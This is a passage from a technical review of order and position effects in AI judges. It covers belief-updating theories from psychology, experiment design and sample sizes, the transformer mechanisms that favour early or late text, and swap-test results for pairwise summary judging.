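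The equation makes the first prediction more precise. The gap between the two orders is αβpn, so doubling the strength of both items should quadruple the gap. An experimenter can measure an item's strength by showing it to the judge alone and recording how far the score moves.

Studies of people give mixed support to the prediction that order has no effect when items agree. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* reports four experiments with 251 experienced auditors, in which order made no significant difference when the evidence was all positive or all negative. But in an experiment in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* where each participant took part in several conditions, recency depended mainly on how far apart two pieces of evidence were in value, whether or not they agreed. A test of an AI judge should use items that agree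 but differ clearly in strength, because two equally strong items would probably show no effect under either account.

The prompt's wording also matters, because the prediction of no order effect holds for evaluation but not for estimation. Asking the judge to rate an answer's quality from 1 to 10 might lead it to average its impressions. Asking "Does this evidence support the claim that the fix works?" is safer.

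The predictions for a single verdict are hard to refute unless the experimenter decides in advance what counts as complex. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996) asked family physicians about a patient with a brief neurological disturbance. The physicians gave a lower probability of a transient ischemic attack, a temporary loss of blood flow to the brain, when the patient's history of lung cancer came at the end. This recency effect appeared whether they gave one judgment or several. Chapman and colleagues concluded that the result contradicts the theory, because they took the theory to predict primacy for a single judgment. A defender could reply that a medical case is complex, so the theory predicts recency. A fairer test would present the same facts in a simple and a complex form. D should be positive for the simple form and negative for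 the complex one.

The human evidence on long series is also unfavourable. Pinsker (2011) ran three experiments with long series of company news that was all good or all bad, and found recency in every condition. In the experiments with 40 items, the effect was larger when people received the news one item at a time. These results show that a long series does not always produce primacy, but they do not directly test the fifth prediction, which is about mixed evidence.

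### Limits of the analogy

The theory attributes recency in complex tasks to people forgetting early items, and primacy in long series to their attention falling as they tire. Neither explanation applies easily to an AI judge. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, can use the whole prompt when it produces a verdict, if the prompt fits within its length limit. It also applies the same learned weights to the fortieth item as to the first.

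An AI judge may show the predicted pattern without the falling attention that causes it in people. The pattern could come from the way attention mechanisms spread weight over a long prompt, or from habits the model picked up from human writing. Falling attention is not inevitable in people either. Pinsker found evidence that private investors can seek information actively enough to prevent it.

The analogy is also weak for reward models that score each step with a number. Such a model usually does not take its own earlier scores as input, so it has no stated belief to adjust, and any recency effect must come from how it processes the text. A judge that gives all its scores in one conversation does have its earlier scores as input, but it might keep later scores consistent with the first. That would produce primacy, the opposite of the first prediction.

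Another difference is the delay before people answer. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reviews experiments and reports that recency usually appears when people answer soon after the last item, and can change to primacy after a long enough delay. Psychologists link this change to short-term and long-term memory. For an AI judge, the nearest counterpart to the delay, though a loose one, is the amount of text between the last item and the question, which is easy to keep the same in every condition.

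The five predictions are therefore hypotheses about how AI judges behave, and do not assume that judges and people share a mechanism. A match in direction would be weak support for the belief-adjustment equation, because many processes can produce recency. The size of the effect is more informative. Under the equation, the gap between the two orders does not depend on the starting belief. Under the weighted Bayesian model, which discounts earlier beliefs on the log-odds scale, it does. For example, if that model keeps 80% of the old log-odds at each step and receives two items with log-likelihood ratios of 1.4 and −1.4, the gap is 0.14 for a judge that starts at 0.5 and 0.09 for one that starts at 0.9. An experimenter could vary the starting belief by stating different success rates for similar cases in the prompt. Even a close fit would show only that the equation describes the scores.

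### Mirrored orders

The main test presents the same evidence in forward and reverse order. This method dates back to at least 1946, when the psychologist Solomon Asch reversed the order of good and bad traits in descriptions of a person. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) applies Asch's approach to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

To test an AI judge, an experimenter could write six items in favour of a claim and six against it, then put each group first in half of the runs. If the theory is right, keeping each group together should produce a larger order effect than mixing the two. Random orders are better for estimating how much order matters in ordinary use.

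The experimenter would then test every combination of order, response mode, complexity and length, which makes 16 conditions with two levels of each. The conditions need to be analyzed separately because the theory predicts that the effect changes direction between them, so combining them could give an average close to zero. The design also lets the experimenter compare a judge's final running score with its single verdict. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) explain in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* that a Bayesian reaches the same belief whether independent evidence arrives piece by piece or all at once, so the score and the verdict should match.

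The results are easier to interpret when the test uses pairs of items with equal and opposite strength. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs from biological data by reversing the direction of an effect, such as a drug increasing a gene's activity, while leaving its statistical significance unchanged. This was not possible for the paper's set of published genetic associations, because the catalogue they came from does not record failures to find an association.

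A judge that keeps a running score should change its beliefs as evidence comes in, so the experimenter needs to know how much change is reasonable. A useful precedent is *Elicitation Matters* (2026), which gave a language model the same observations in different orders and recorded its accuracy and confidence after each one. It compared the model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function, which reaches the same final state whatever order the observations come in.

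### Moving one item through neutral filler

Mirrored orders show the direction of the effect, but not which positions affect the judgment most. To measure that, an experimenter can move one strong item through a series of neutral ones. Igoe and colleagues put one persuasive experimental result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten, and kept the other nine results in the same order. An earlier pilot used lists of 16, but one of the three datasets had too little neutral material for lists that long.

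The researchers compared the judge's belief when the item came first with its average belief when the item came fourth, seventh or tenth. Comparing only the first and last positions would have missed the order effect in one of their models, where the item had about as much influence at the end as at the beginning but a different amount in the middle.

This experiment can also distinguish between the two psychological models. In the belief-adjustment equation, a neutral item has a strength of zero and leaves the belief unchanged, so a strong item should have the same effect anywhere in a short series. In the weighted Bayesian model, every new item, even a neutral one, weakens the old belief. If the judge keeps 88% of its previous log-odds each time, an item at position 1 of 10 has 32% of the influence of the same item at position 10. This comparison only works if the filler items are neutral,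 so the experimenter should first check that they do not move the score when shown alone.

### Noise and informative order

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some differences between orders are due to chance. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of accepting a piece of work whatever the order. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even with identical prompts. If an experimenter swaps the order and the verdict changes in 18% of cases, that is no evidence of an order effect. Running each prompt more than once without changes measures this baseline rate of disagreement.

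Researchers also need to check the items for clues to their original order, such as dates, phrases like "the second test", and references to earlier items. One check is to shuffle the items and ask people to restore the original order. If they do better than chance, the items still contain clues. Causal stories need particular care because reversing a story may make it harder to follow, which is a different effect from giving more weight to early or late evidence. Qiao and Lagnado note that in a 1992 study by Pennington and Hastie, jurors' decisions depended on whether the evidence followed the order of the story or was grouped by legal issue.

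Ambiguous items can cause a similar problem. In Adelman's work with air-defence officers, the same fact could mean different things depending on what came before it. Such a change in meaning is still an order effect if the order was arbitrary, but it does not show that the judge gives more weight to a particular position. An experimenter who wants to measure weight alone should use items with one plausible reading.

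### How many runs

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect an order effect of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores within each order have a standard deviation of 0.15. With a 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting the effect (the test's power), the number of runs needed in each order is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.05² ≈ 141.

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 from the 80% power. The test needs about 282 independent runs in total. Running one case 282 times would measure the order effect for that case precisely, but would not show whether the effect holds for other cases.

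Experiments with people are often much smaller. In the mixed experiment by Qiao and Lagnado, the average probability of guilt differed by 0.053 between the two orders, and the published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.23. With 93 participants, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14. The same chance of detecting a difference of 0.053 would have required about 306 people in each order.

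Pairing can greatly reduce the number of runs. In a paired test, the judge scores every case in both orders, and the experimenter analyses the difference within each case. Suppose one case scores 0.70 and 0.66, and another scores 0.40 and 0.36. The cases are far apart, but the order effect is 0.04 in both. If r is the correlation between the scores in the two orders, the number of cases needed is

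n = 141 × (1 − r).

If r = 0.75, the experimenter needs about 35 cases and 70 runs, a quarter as many runs as in the unpaired test. Pairing does not reduce the number of runs if r = 0.

Pairing is riskier with people, because they may remember the first version. Kóbor and colleagues used separate groups in their gambling experiment to limit this carry-over, which meant accepting differences between the groups. Biswas and colleagues found that carry-over can occur even between different tasks. When people's estimate of an AI system's accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next task was 3–4 points higher. An AI judge avoids the problem if each run starts in a new conversation with no stored memory.

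Repeating the same prompt and averaging the scores reduces random noise further, but if some cases show primacy and others recency, only more cases will improve the estimate of the average effect. The amount of noise also varies between models. Igoe and colleagues measured how written reasoning changed the position effect in two models, using 768 cases for each, and the 95% interval for one model was about five times as wide as for the other. Running a small pilot for each judge is therefore better than assuming a standard deviation of 0.15.

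Testing whether the order effect differs between response modes takes more data, because the experimenter has to compare two differences. Without pairing, detecting a difference of 0.05 in D between modes takes about 283 runs in each of the four combinations of order and mode. For short, simple sets, the theory predicts opposite effects in the two modes. If D is 0.05 for a single verdict and −0.05 for a running score, the difference is 0.10 and about 71 runs per combination are enough.

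The prediction that order has no effect when all the items agree needs a different kind of test, because a small study can miss a real effect. The experimenter should choose the largest effect too small to matter, then test whether D is within that limit in both directions. If the limit is 0.05 and the true effect is zero, an unpaired test with the same standard deviation and power needs about 154 runs in each order.

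## How a transformer comes to weigh early and late text differently

An order effect in an AI judge may come from the design of the network, since fatigue and forgetting do not easily explain it. Some parts of a transformer increase the influence of early text and others that of late text, and training can change the balance between them.

### Attention, the causal mask and positional encoding

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens. Information moves between tokens only in this step.

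To set the weights, the model computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. It compares one token's query with another's key to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In "the patch failed because it was incomplete", most of the weight for the token "it" might go to "patch".

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Developers use the mask because they train models to predict the next token, and a model that could look ahead would copy the answer. If a judge model reads a witness statement before an alibi, it can process the alibi in light of the statement, but its representation of the statement cannot reflect the alibi. Only tokens after the alibi can draw on the full text of both.

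Apart from the mask, attention does not take word order into account, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. Positional encoding supplies information about order. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, adds a learned vector for each position (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*). Many newer models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends on their content and the distance between them. Another method, ALiBi, lowers the score by a penalty that grows with distance.

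### How early tokens gain influence

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over every token the mask allows. In the first layer, token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 puts half its attention on each of the first two tokens, and token 3 puts a third on each of the three.

In the second layer, token 3 again takes a third from each token, but their vectors are now mixtures. The original tokens' shares in the result are:

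Token 1: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.61

Token 2: 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.28

Token 3: 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11

Token 1 can reach the end directly, through token 2 or through token 3, whereas token 3 can reach it only through itself. After a third layer, the shares for tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The mask alone produces this pattern, whatever the tokens mean.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a formula for the same process in long prompts. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, its influence on the last token after H layers of even attention is proportional to

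(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

In a one-layer transformer, every position has equal influence, but in a two-layer transformer, a token 10% of the way through the prompt has about 22 times the influence of a token 90% of the way through.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for uneven attention, which is what trained models have. Softmax can make a weight very small but never zero, so early tokens can always influence later ones indirectly. If the network consists only of attention layers and its weights stay within fixed bounds, the first token's share of influence approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. Restricting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows this convergence but doesn't stop it.

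Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item in a list of eight and give its label. The match was equally likely to be at any position in the training lists, but the networks still did better when it came early, and this bias grew with the number of layers, whichever positional encoding they used.

This theory may help explain attention sinks, which are positions, usually the first, that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured the sink in GPT-2 on 300 short pieces of prose, mathematics and code. On average, tokens in the second half of each text directed 56% of their attention to the first position. Blanking out the first token's content did not change that figure, but replacing its positional vector with the one for the second position reduced it to 2%. They traced the sink to three interacting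 components of GPT-2. Other models have sinks despite lacking one or more of these components, so the mechanism must differ between architectures.

An attention sink does not necessarily favour the first piece of evidence, because the first token in a judge's prompt is usually a formatting marker or the start of the instructions, and the evidence may begin hundreds of tokens later. Wu and colleagues' upper limit on a token's share falls with each later position, so early evidence has a higher limit than late evidence, but the limit does not determine the actual shares.

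### Why distance-sensitive encodings favour late tokens

A judge writes its verdict at the end of the prompt, so an encoding that favours nearby tokens favours late evidence. Suppose that in the three-token example each extra step of distance halves the attention weight. After one layer, token 3 draws 0.14 from token 1, 0.29 from token 2 and 0.57 from itself. After two layers the shares are nearly equal (0.32, 0.35 and 0.33), and after three layers token 1 has the largest share, 0.48. The shares change because the mask shifts weight towards early tokens with each added layer, even though the encoding favours late tokens within every layer.

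Wu and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off under an ALiBi-style penalty. If the penalty is m per token of distance and the network has t layers, the token with the most influence lies about

t / (e^m − 1)

tokens back from the end. With m = 0.5, that is about 18 tokens back for 12 layers and 74 for 48 layers. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards the end of the prompt, and more layers move it towards the start.

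RoPE has a similar but weaker effect in their analysis, which focuses on the slowly rotating parts of the encoding that models seem to use most. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) also proves, under certain conditions, that RoPE favours nearby tokens, although the bias oscillates at extreme distances. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) likewise concludes that causal attention generally favours distant content and RoPE nearby content.

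### Residual connections and the missing collapse

If the first token took almost all the influence in a deep network, a model with 80 layers could hardly use the end of its prompt. Real models plainly can, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged this gap between their theory and observation as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain it with residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so each token carries its own vector forward and attention only modifies it. They describe each layer as

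new mixture = (1 − λ) × the token's own vector + λ × the attention average,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the relative strength of attention in that layer. Wu and colleagues' theorem is the case λ = 1. The table shows how much of token 3's final vector comes from each token in the three-token example.

| Setup | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention, no residual connection | 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
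| Even attention, no residual connection | 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Attention halves with distance, no residual connection | 2 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Attention halves with distance, no residual connection | 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Even attention, residual connection with λ = 0.5 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Even attention, residual connection with λ = 0.5 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

With the residual connection, the middle token has the least influence, which gives a U-shaped profile. The last token has the most influence after two layers and the first token has the most after three, so the same mechanism can give more weight to either end.

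A residual connection alone does not prevent collapse. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, in an infinitely deep network, influence collapses onto the first token if and only if the sum of λ over all the layers is infinite. Real networks have a limited number of layers, so how far influence collapses depends on the size of λ. In the three-token example, token 3 keeps about two millionths of its own vector after 32 layers if λ is 0.5 in every layer, and about a third if λ is 0.05.

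The researchers estimated λ for each layer of ten trained models of 3 billion to 176 billion parameters by comparing the size of attention's contribution with that of the vector it modifies. They then predicted how much each position in a 256-token text influences the model's next word. To measure this influence, they calculated how much a tiny change to each token would alter the probability of that word. They scored the gap between prediction and measurement from 0, for identical profiles, to 1, for influence concentrated at opposite ends of the text. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the gap averaged 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half and 0.09 with the estimated values.

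This strongly supports the theory as an account of influence, especially for the ALiBi models, where the researchers removed all content from the attention scores and still predicted the profile well. Removing content from the RoPE models' scores would have removed the positional signal too, so they used average attention patterns from the trained network instead, which makes the prediction less independent. They also strengthened or weakened attention in six models, and the theory correctly predicted whether influence would move towards the start or the end in all 24 comparisons.

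Chowdhury shows that the U-shape does not need training. A 24-layer version of Qwen2-0.5B with random weights already had it, and removing RoPE barely changed the profile. RoPE could still favour late tokens in trained models. Before training, queries and keys point in random directions, so rotating them favours no particular distance, and the model has to learn any such preference.

After training, the same model kept the U-shape but developed sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks appeared at the boundaries between excerpts. A judge reading a file of separate reports might therefore be affected by a passage's position within its report as well as within the file.

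### Training and "lost in the middle"

"Lost in the middle" is the tendency of language models to use information less well when it is in the middle of a long prompt. As Chowdhury recounts, Liu and colleagues described it in 2023 after moving the relevant document around in question-answering prompts. GPT-3.5 and Claude models did well when the document was near the beginning or end and much worse when it was in the middle.

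Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that this pattern is partly an adaptation to training, much as some psychologists explain similar patterns in human memory. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. When the task was to repeat the whole list in any order, the models recalled nearly everything but tended to start from the beginning. When the task was to repeat only the last one to seven words, recall was better towards the end. Training on both tasks together gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model still recalled almost every word, but began its answers from both ends of the list.

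Late words have an advantage because the task asks for them more often. The advantage for early words is harder to explain, because repeating the whole list requires every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues therefore gave the same task to two other types of network. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates an internal memory, showed strong primacy. T5, an encoder–decoder model whose encoder reads the whole list in both directions, did not show strong primacy and was about equally likely to start from any word. This fits the idea that one-directional reading causes primacy, but the two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

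The researchers also disabled the attention layers with strong sinks. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, this removed the U-shape and lowered recall across the whole list. It had no significant effect on models that only had to repeat the last few words. Attention sinks therefore seem to help a model retrieve information from the whole list, although disabling an entire layer removes more than its attention sink.

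Wu and colleagues found a similar role for data. Their small networks developed a "lost in the middle" pattern when the correct item in the training lists was always first or last, but not when it was equally likely to be anywhere. This is compatible with Chowdhury's finding of a U-shape in an untrained network, because the two studies measured different things. Chowdhury measured how strongly each position can affect the network's internal state, while Wu and colleagues measured how often the network retrieved the right answer. A network can start with U-shaped influence and still learn to answer well from every position if its training requires that.

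### Models without attention

State-space models do not use attention. They compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size and update it with each token. In simplified form,

new memory = A × old memory + B × new token,

where A sets how much of the old memory survives and B how strongly the new token enters. If A is 0.9, an item keeps 12% of its original strength after 20 more tokens, and if A is 0.99, it keeps 82%. Since older items have faded more, one would expect recency.

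Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, nevertheless found a U-shape, with recall best for facts near the beginning and end of a list. They gave two Mamba models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, lists of 8 to 128 facts such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked about one of them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small group of memory channels lost information very slowly. Blocking the first fact from these channels sharply reduced the model's recall of it, while blocking it from the same number of randomly chosen channels had little effect.

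Slow fading explains why the first fact survives, but not why it survives better than those in the middle. Mamba's memory normally starts empty, which may favor the first facts. In another experiment, the researchers started one layer's memory with random values instead, and recall of the middle facts improved and the U-shape flattened.

Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, found primacy in S4, an earlier state-space model, after training it to recognise which numbers had appeared in a random list. The training data contained no human language, so the model could not have learned primacy from human writing. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, showed no primacy on the same task, although Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network did on theirs. Reading one item at a time therefore does not guarantee primacy. But a model can show primacy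 without attention, so replacing transformers with another architecture would not necessarily remove order effects from AI judges.

### Close to Bayesian on average

Chlon and colleagues trace order dependence to positional encoding. They reset the position numbers in Qwen2.5-7B and also trained small transformers from scratch to predict coin flips, using one of four kinds of positional encoding or none. Shuffling the earlier flips slightly changed the prediction with any of the four encodings, but without one it changed the prediction only by rounding error.

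They conclude that order dependence comes from the positional encoding and not from the architecture, but they built their small models so that shuffling the input could change the output only when an encoding was present. The conclusion is too strong for AI judges, because most of them have a causal mask, and Wu and colleagues showed that the mask creates a bias towards early positions even without an encoding.

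Their other main finding is that a model can depend on order and still be close to Bayesian when one averages its predictions over many orders. They measure error as the extra prediction loss compared with the Bayesian answer, and prove that

average error of a single order = error of the averaged prediction + cost of order,

where the cost of order is never negative. Suppose the Bayesian probability is 0.70, and the model gives 0.60 in one order and 0.80 in the other. The averaged prediction is exactly right, so the whole error is the cost of order. A judge that accepts work above 0.75 would still accept it in one order and reject it in the other.

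On sequences of 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's prediction from a single order was about 0.02 bits from the Bayesian prediction, and averaging over orders reduced the gap to about 0.002 bits. Those errors are tiny, but coin flips are much simpler than evidence about an agent's conduct. Chlon and colleagues also tested 3,059 factual questions, each with 3 to 60 passages of evidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over orders was equivalent to giving the correct answer about 11% more probability per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was about 1%. Both are transformers of similar size that use RoPE, so the general design does not determine how much order matters.

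### From influence to verdicts

Herasimchyk and colleagues measure how strongly a token can influence the model's prediction of the next word, but not whether a passage counts for or against the work under review. An agent's early mistake could have a large influence because the judge penalises it, or because the judge uses it to explain a later recovery. The researchers leave the link between their influence profiles and task performance to future work.

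A judge's internal activity can also contain information that does not determine its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is worse. Their verdicts matched human labels only 46% of the time, even after the researchers combined both candidate orders to cancel position bias. A simple classifier trained on the same judges' internal activity matched the labels 85% of the time. The classifier probably succeeded partly by learning to reverse the judges' preference for superficial features, because its accuracy fell to 69% once the researchers removed the influence of features such as length and position, though this was still well above the 51% they got with shuffled labels. In separate experiments, editing activity in the middle of the network changed verdicts and helped locate the pathways that carry position bias.

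A judge's internal activity can help predict which of its verdicts depend on order. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, recorded activity in four small judges just before each gave its verdict on a pair of answers, and trained a classifier to predict whether swapping the answers would change the winner. Given one pair whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict did not, the classifier rated the first as more likely to flip 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. They caution that this does not show that the judge uses the signal to reach its verdict.

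The four judges also differed in how often the order of the answers changed their verdict. Swapping the answers changed the winner in 50% of pairs for the smallest of three Qwen3 models, 31% for the middle one and 37% for the largest. The theories of position bias do not predict these differences, because they describe some forces that favor early text and others that favor late text. The balance between them depends on the strength of attention in each layer, the positional encoding, the training data and the position of the evidence in the prompt.

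Developers also can't infer a judge's order bias from that of a related model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, a result statistically indistinguishable from an even split. With so few questions, the difference between the two judges could be due to chance, so a developer would need to test each judge on a larger set.

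## Order of the candidates in pairwise and rubric judging

A swap test shows a judge the same two candidates in both orders. Researchers can run it without knowing which candidate is better. If reversing two summaries changes the winner, at least one of the verdicts must be wrong, as Zarei, Chang and colleagues point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026).

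### What the swap test measures

Suppose the judge must name a winner. Let f be the share of pairs on which it picks the first slot twice, and s the share on which it picks the second slot twice. On the remaining pairs it picks the same candidate twice, so its verdict is consistent. Then

swap-flip rate = f + s,

consistency = 1 − (f + s),

direction = f − s.

A positive direction means that the judge favours the first slot. Some papers instead report how often the first slot wins across all verdicts, which equals 0.5 + (f − s)/2. By this measure, a judge with f = s = 0.25 looks unbiased because it chooses each slot half the time, even though swapping the candidates changes the winner in half of the pairs.

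*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half, in either direction. The distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If Qwen named a winner every time, its swap-flip rate was at least 38%, twice its distance. The near-zero figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro does not show that its flip rate was low, because flips that favor the first slot and flips that favor the second cancel out in this measure.

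Norman and colleagues had predicted that three reasoning models would have slot preferences below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038, while GPT-5.4 was at 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.094. Small, cheap models tended to have the largest slot preferences, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4-mini, whose preference of 0.013 was smaller than GPT-5.4's.

Repeating the same prompt is no substitute for swapping the order of the candidates, because a judge that always chooses the first slot gives the same verdict on every run. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs but still had slot preferences above 0.10. A judge that is consistent under swapping can also be wrong, since one that always picked the longer answer would pass every swap test.

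### A model of slot preference

A simple model separates the quality of the candidates from the pull of the slot. The probability that the first-shown candidate wins is

σ(Δ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here Δ is the first-shown candidate's quality advantage, as the judge assesses it, and b is the judge's bias toward the first slot, both in log-odds. If b is negative, the judge favours the second slot. This model is the usual formula for training reward models on pairs, plus a term for order. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses it as part of a method for correcting judges.

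Suppose candidate A has an advantage of 0.4 over candidate B, and the bias toward the first position is b = 1.2. When A comes first, it wins with probability σ(0.4 + 1.2) = σ(1.6), or 83%. When B comes first, B wins with probability σ(−0.4 + 1.2) = σ(0.8), or 69%, which leaves 31% for A. The judge is therefore more likely to pick whichever candidate comes first.

A's log-odds of winning are 1.6 in one order and −0.8 in the other. Their average, 0.4, is A's true advantage, and half their difference, 1.2, is the effect of position. An advantage of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 57%, which still favours A but understates its advantage.

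Judging a pair in only one order cannot separate the difference in quality between the candidates from the judge's slot preference. Log-odds of 1.6 could mean that one candidate is much better and the judge has no slot preference, or that the candidates are equal and the judge strongly prefers one slot. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that judging the same pair in both orders is enough to separate the two effects, as long as the slot preference is equally strong each time.

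Cai and colleagues show that b can also be found from a set of comparisons in which no pair appears twice. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The quality advantages of A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to zero because the comparisons form a cycle. The three log-odds of choosing the first-shown candidate therefore add up to 3b.

A candidate's position matters most when the candidates are close in quality. The table shows A's chance of winning in each position when b = 1.2.

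| A's quality advantage | A shown first | A shown second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| 0.4 | 83% | 31% | 52 points |
| 1 | 90% | 45% | 45 points |
| 2 | 96% | 69% | 27 points |
| 4 | 99% | 94% | 5 points |

If a judge always gives the more probable verdict, swapping the candidates changes the winner exactly when the quality advantage is smaller in absolute value than the slot effect, b. With b = 1.2, such a judge would flip on the first three rows but not the last two. The flip rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge. For the same b, a benchmark with mostly close contests will produce more flips than one that compares strong models with weak ones. Zarei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues that found stronger position bias when the quality gap was smaller.

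### Flip rates in summary judging

Zarei and colleagues measured flip rates on pairs of summaries that were deliberately hard to separate. Four language models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, then revised each summary until it was about a tenth of the article's length. Controlling length in this way reduced the longer summary's win rate from about 74% to about 57% of the comparisons in which the judge chose a winner.

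Four summaries of each article make six pairs, so each judge assessed 1,200 pairs in both orders. Each judge did this twice, once with the article before the two summaries and once with the article after them. The judges had to choose a winner.

| Judge | Place of the article | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Swap-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before the summaries | 52% | 1% | 53% |
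| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After the summaries | 7% | 26% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before the summaries | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After the summaries | 10% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before the summaries | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | After the summaries | 8% | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before the summaries | 19% | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After the summaries | 11% | 12% | 24% |

The flip rates range from 24% to 53%, and no layout was best for every judge. Three of the four judges favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, although GPT-OSS-120b's preference was tiny when the article came last.

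A general preference for early or late text does not easily explain this. A judge that gave more weight to text near the end of the prompt would favour the second summary in both layouts, and only GPT-4o-mini did so. In the model, b depends on both the judge and the prompt, and rearranging the prompt can change its sign.

Some of the flips were noise. The researchers ran identical prompts three times on 50 of the articles, with the article after the summaries. GPT-4o-mini changed fewer than 2% of its verdicts between runs, so almost all of its 46% flip rate must come from the swap. GPT-OSS-120b changed about 15%, so random variation could account for more than half of its 24% flip rate.

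The pairs that flipped were barely more similar in wording and content than the pairs that did not. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that pairs close in quality flip more often, because nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases of one another and similarity is only a rough guide to a difference in quality. Zarei and colleagues suggest that the judge falls back on position when it can't find a clear difference. The results fit this explanation, but the similarity measures could not confirm it.

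The verdicts that stayed the same after the swap rarely formed cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Among sets of three summaries where the judge gave a consistent winner for every pair, at most 1.7% contained a cycle. However, such sets could be scarce. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, only 117 of 800 qualified.

### What an "equal" option changes

Forcing a choice makes a judge name a winner even when it finds the candidates equally good, and hides how often that happens. Suppose a judge picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. It might have a preference every time, or it might prefer A 30% of the time, prefer B 20% of the time, and find them equal the other 50%. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish between such cases.

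An "equal" option lets the judge report ties, but the judge may then call the candidates equal in one order and choose a winner in the other. Zarei and colleagues therefore count as disagreements both reversals, where the judge picks the same slot in both orders, and cases where it says "equal" in only one order. If it says "equal" in both orders, its verdict is consistent, but the comparison produces no winner.

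The results for GPT-5-mini with the article first show the trade-off.

| Outcome across the two orders | Forced choice | "Equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Same summary wins both times | 73% | 48% |
| Same slot wins both times | 27% | 13% |
| "Equal" in one order only | – | 26% |
| "Equal" in both orders | – | 13% |

Allowing ties cut reversals by half but raised total disagreement from 27% to 39%. Across the eight combinations of judge and layout, it reduced reversals in seven but increased total disagreement in six. A flip rate from a forced-choice test is therefore not comparable with one from a test that allows ties, unless the researchers also report the mixed cases, where the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other.

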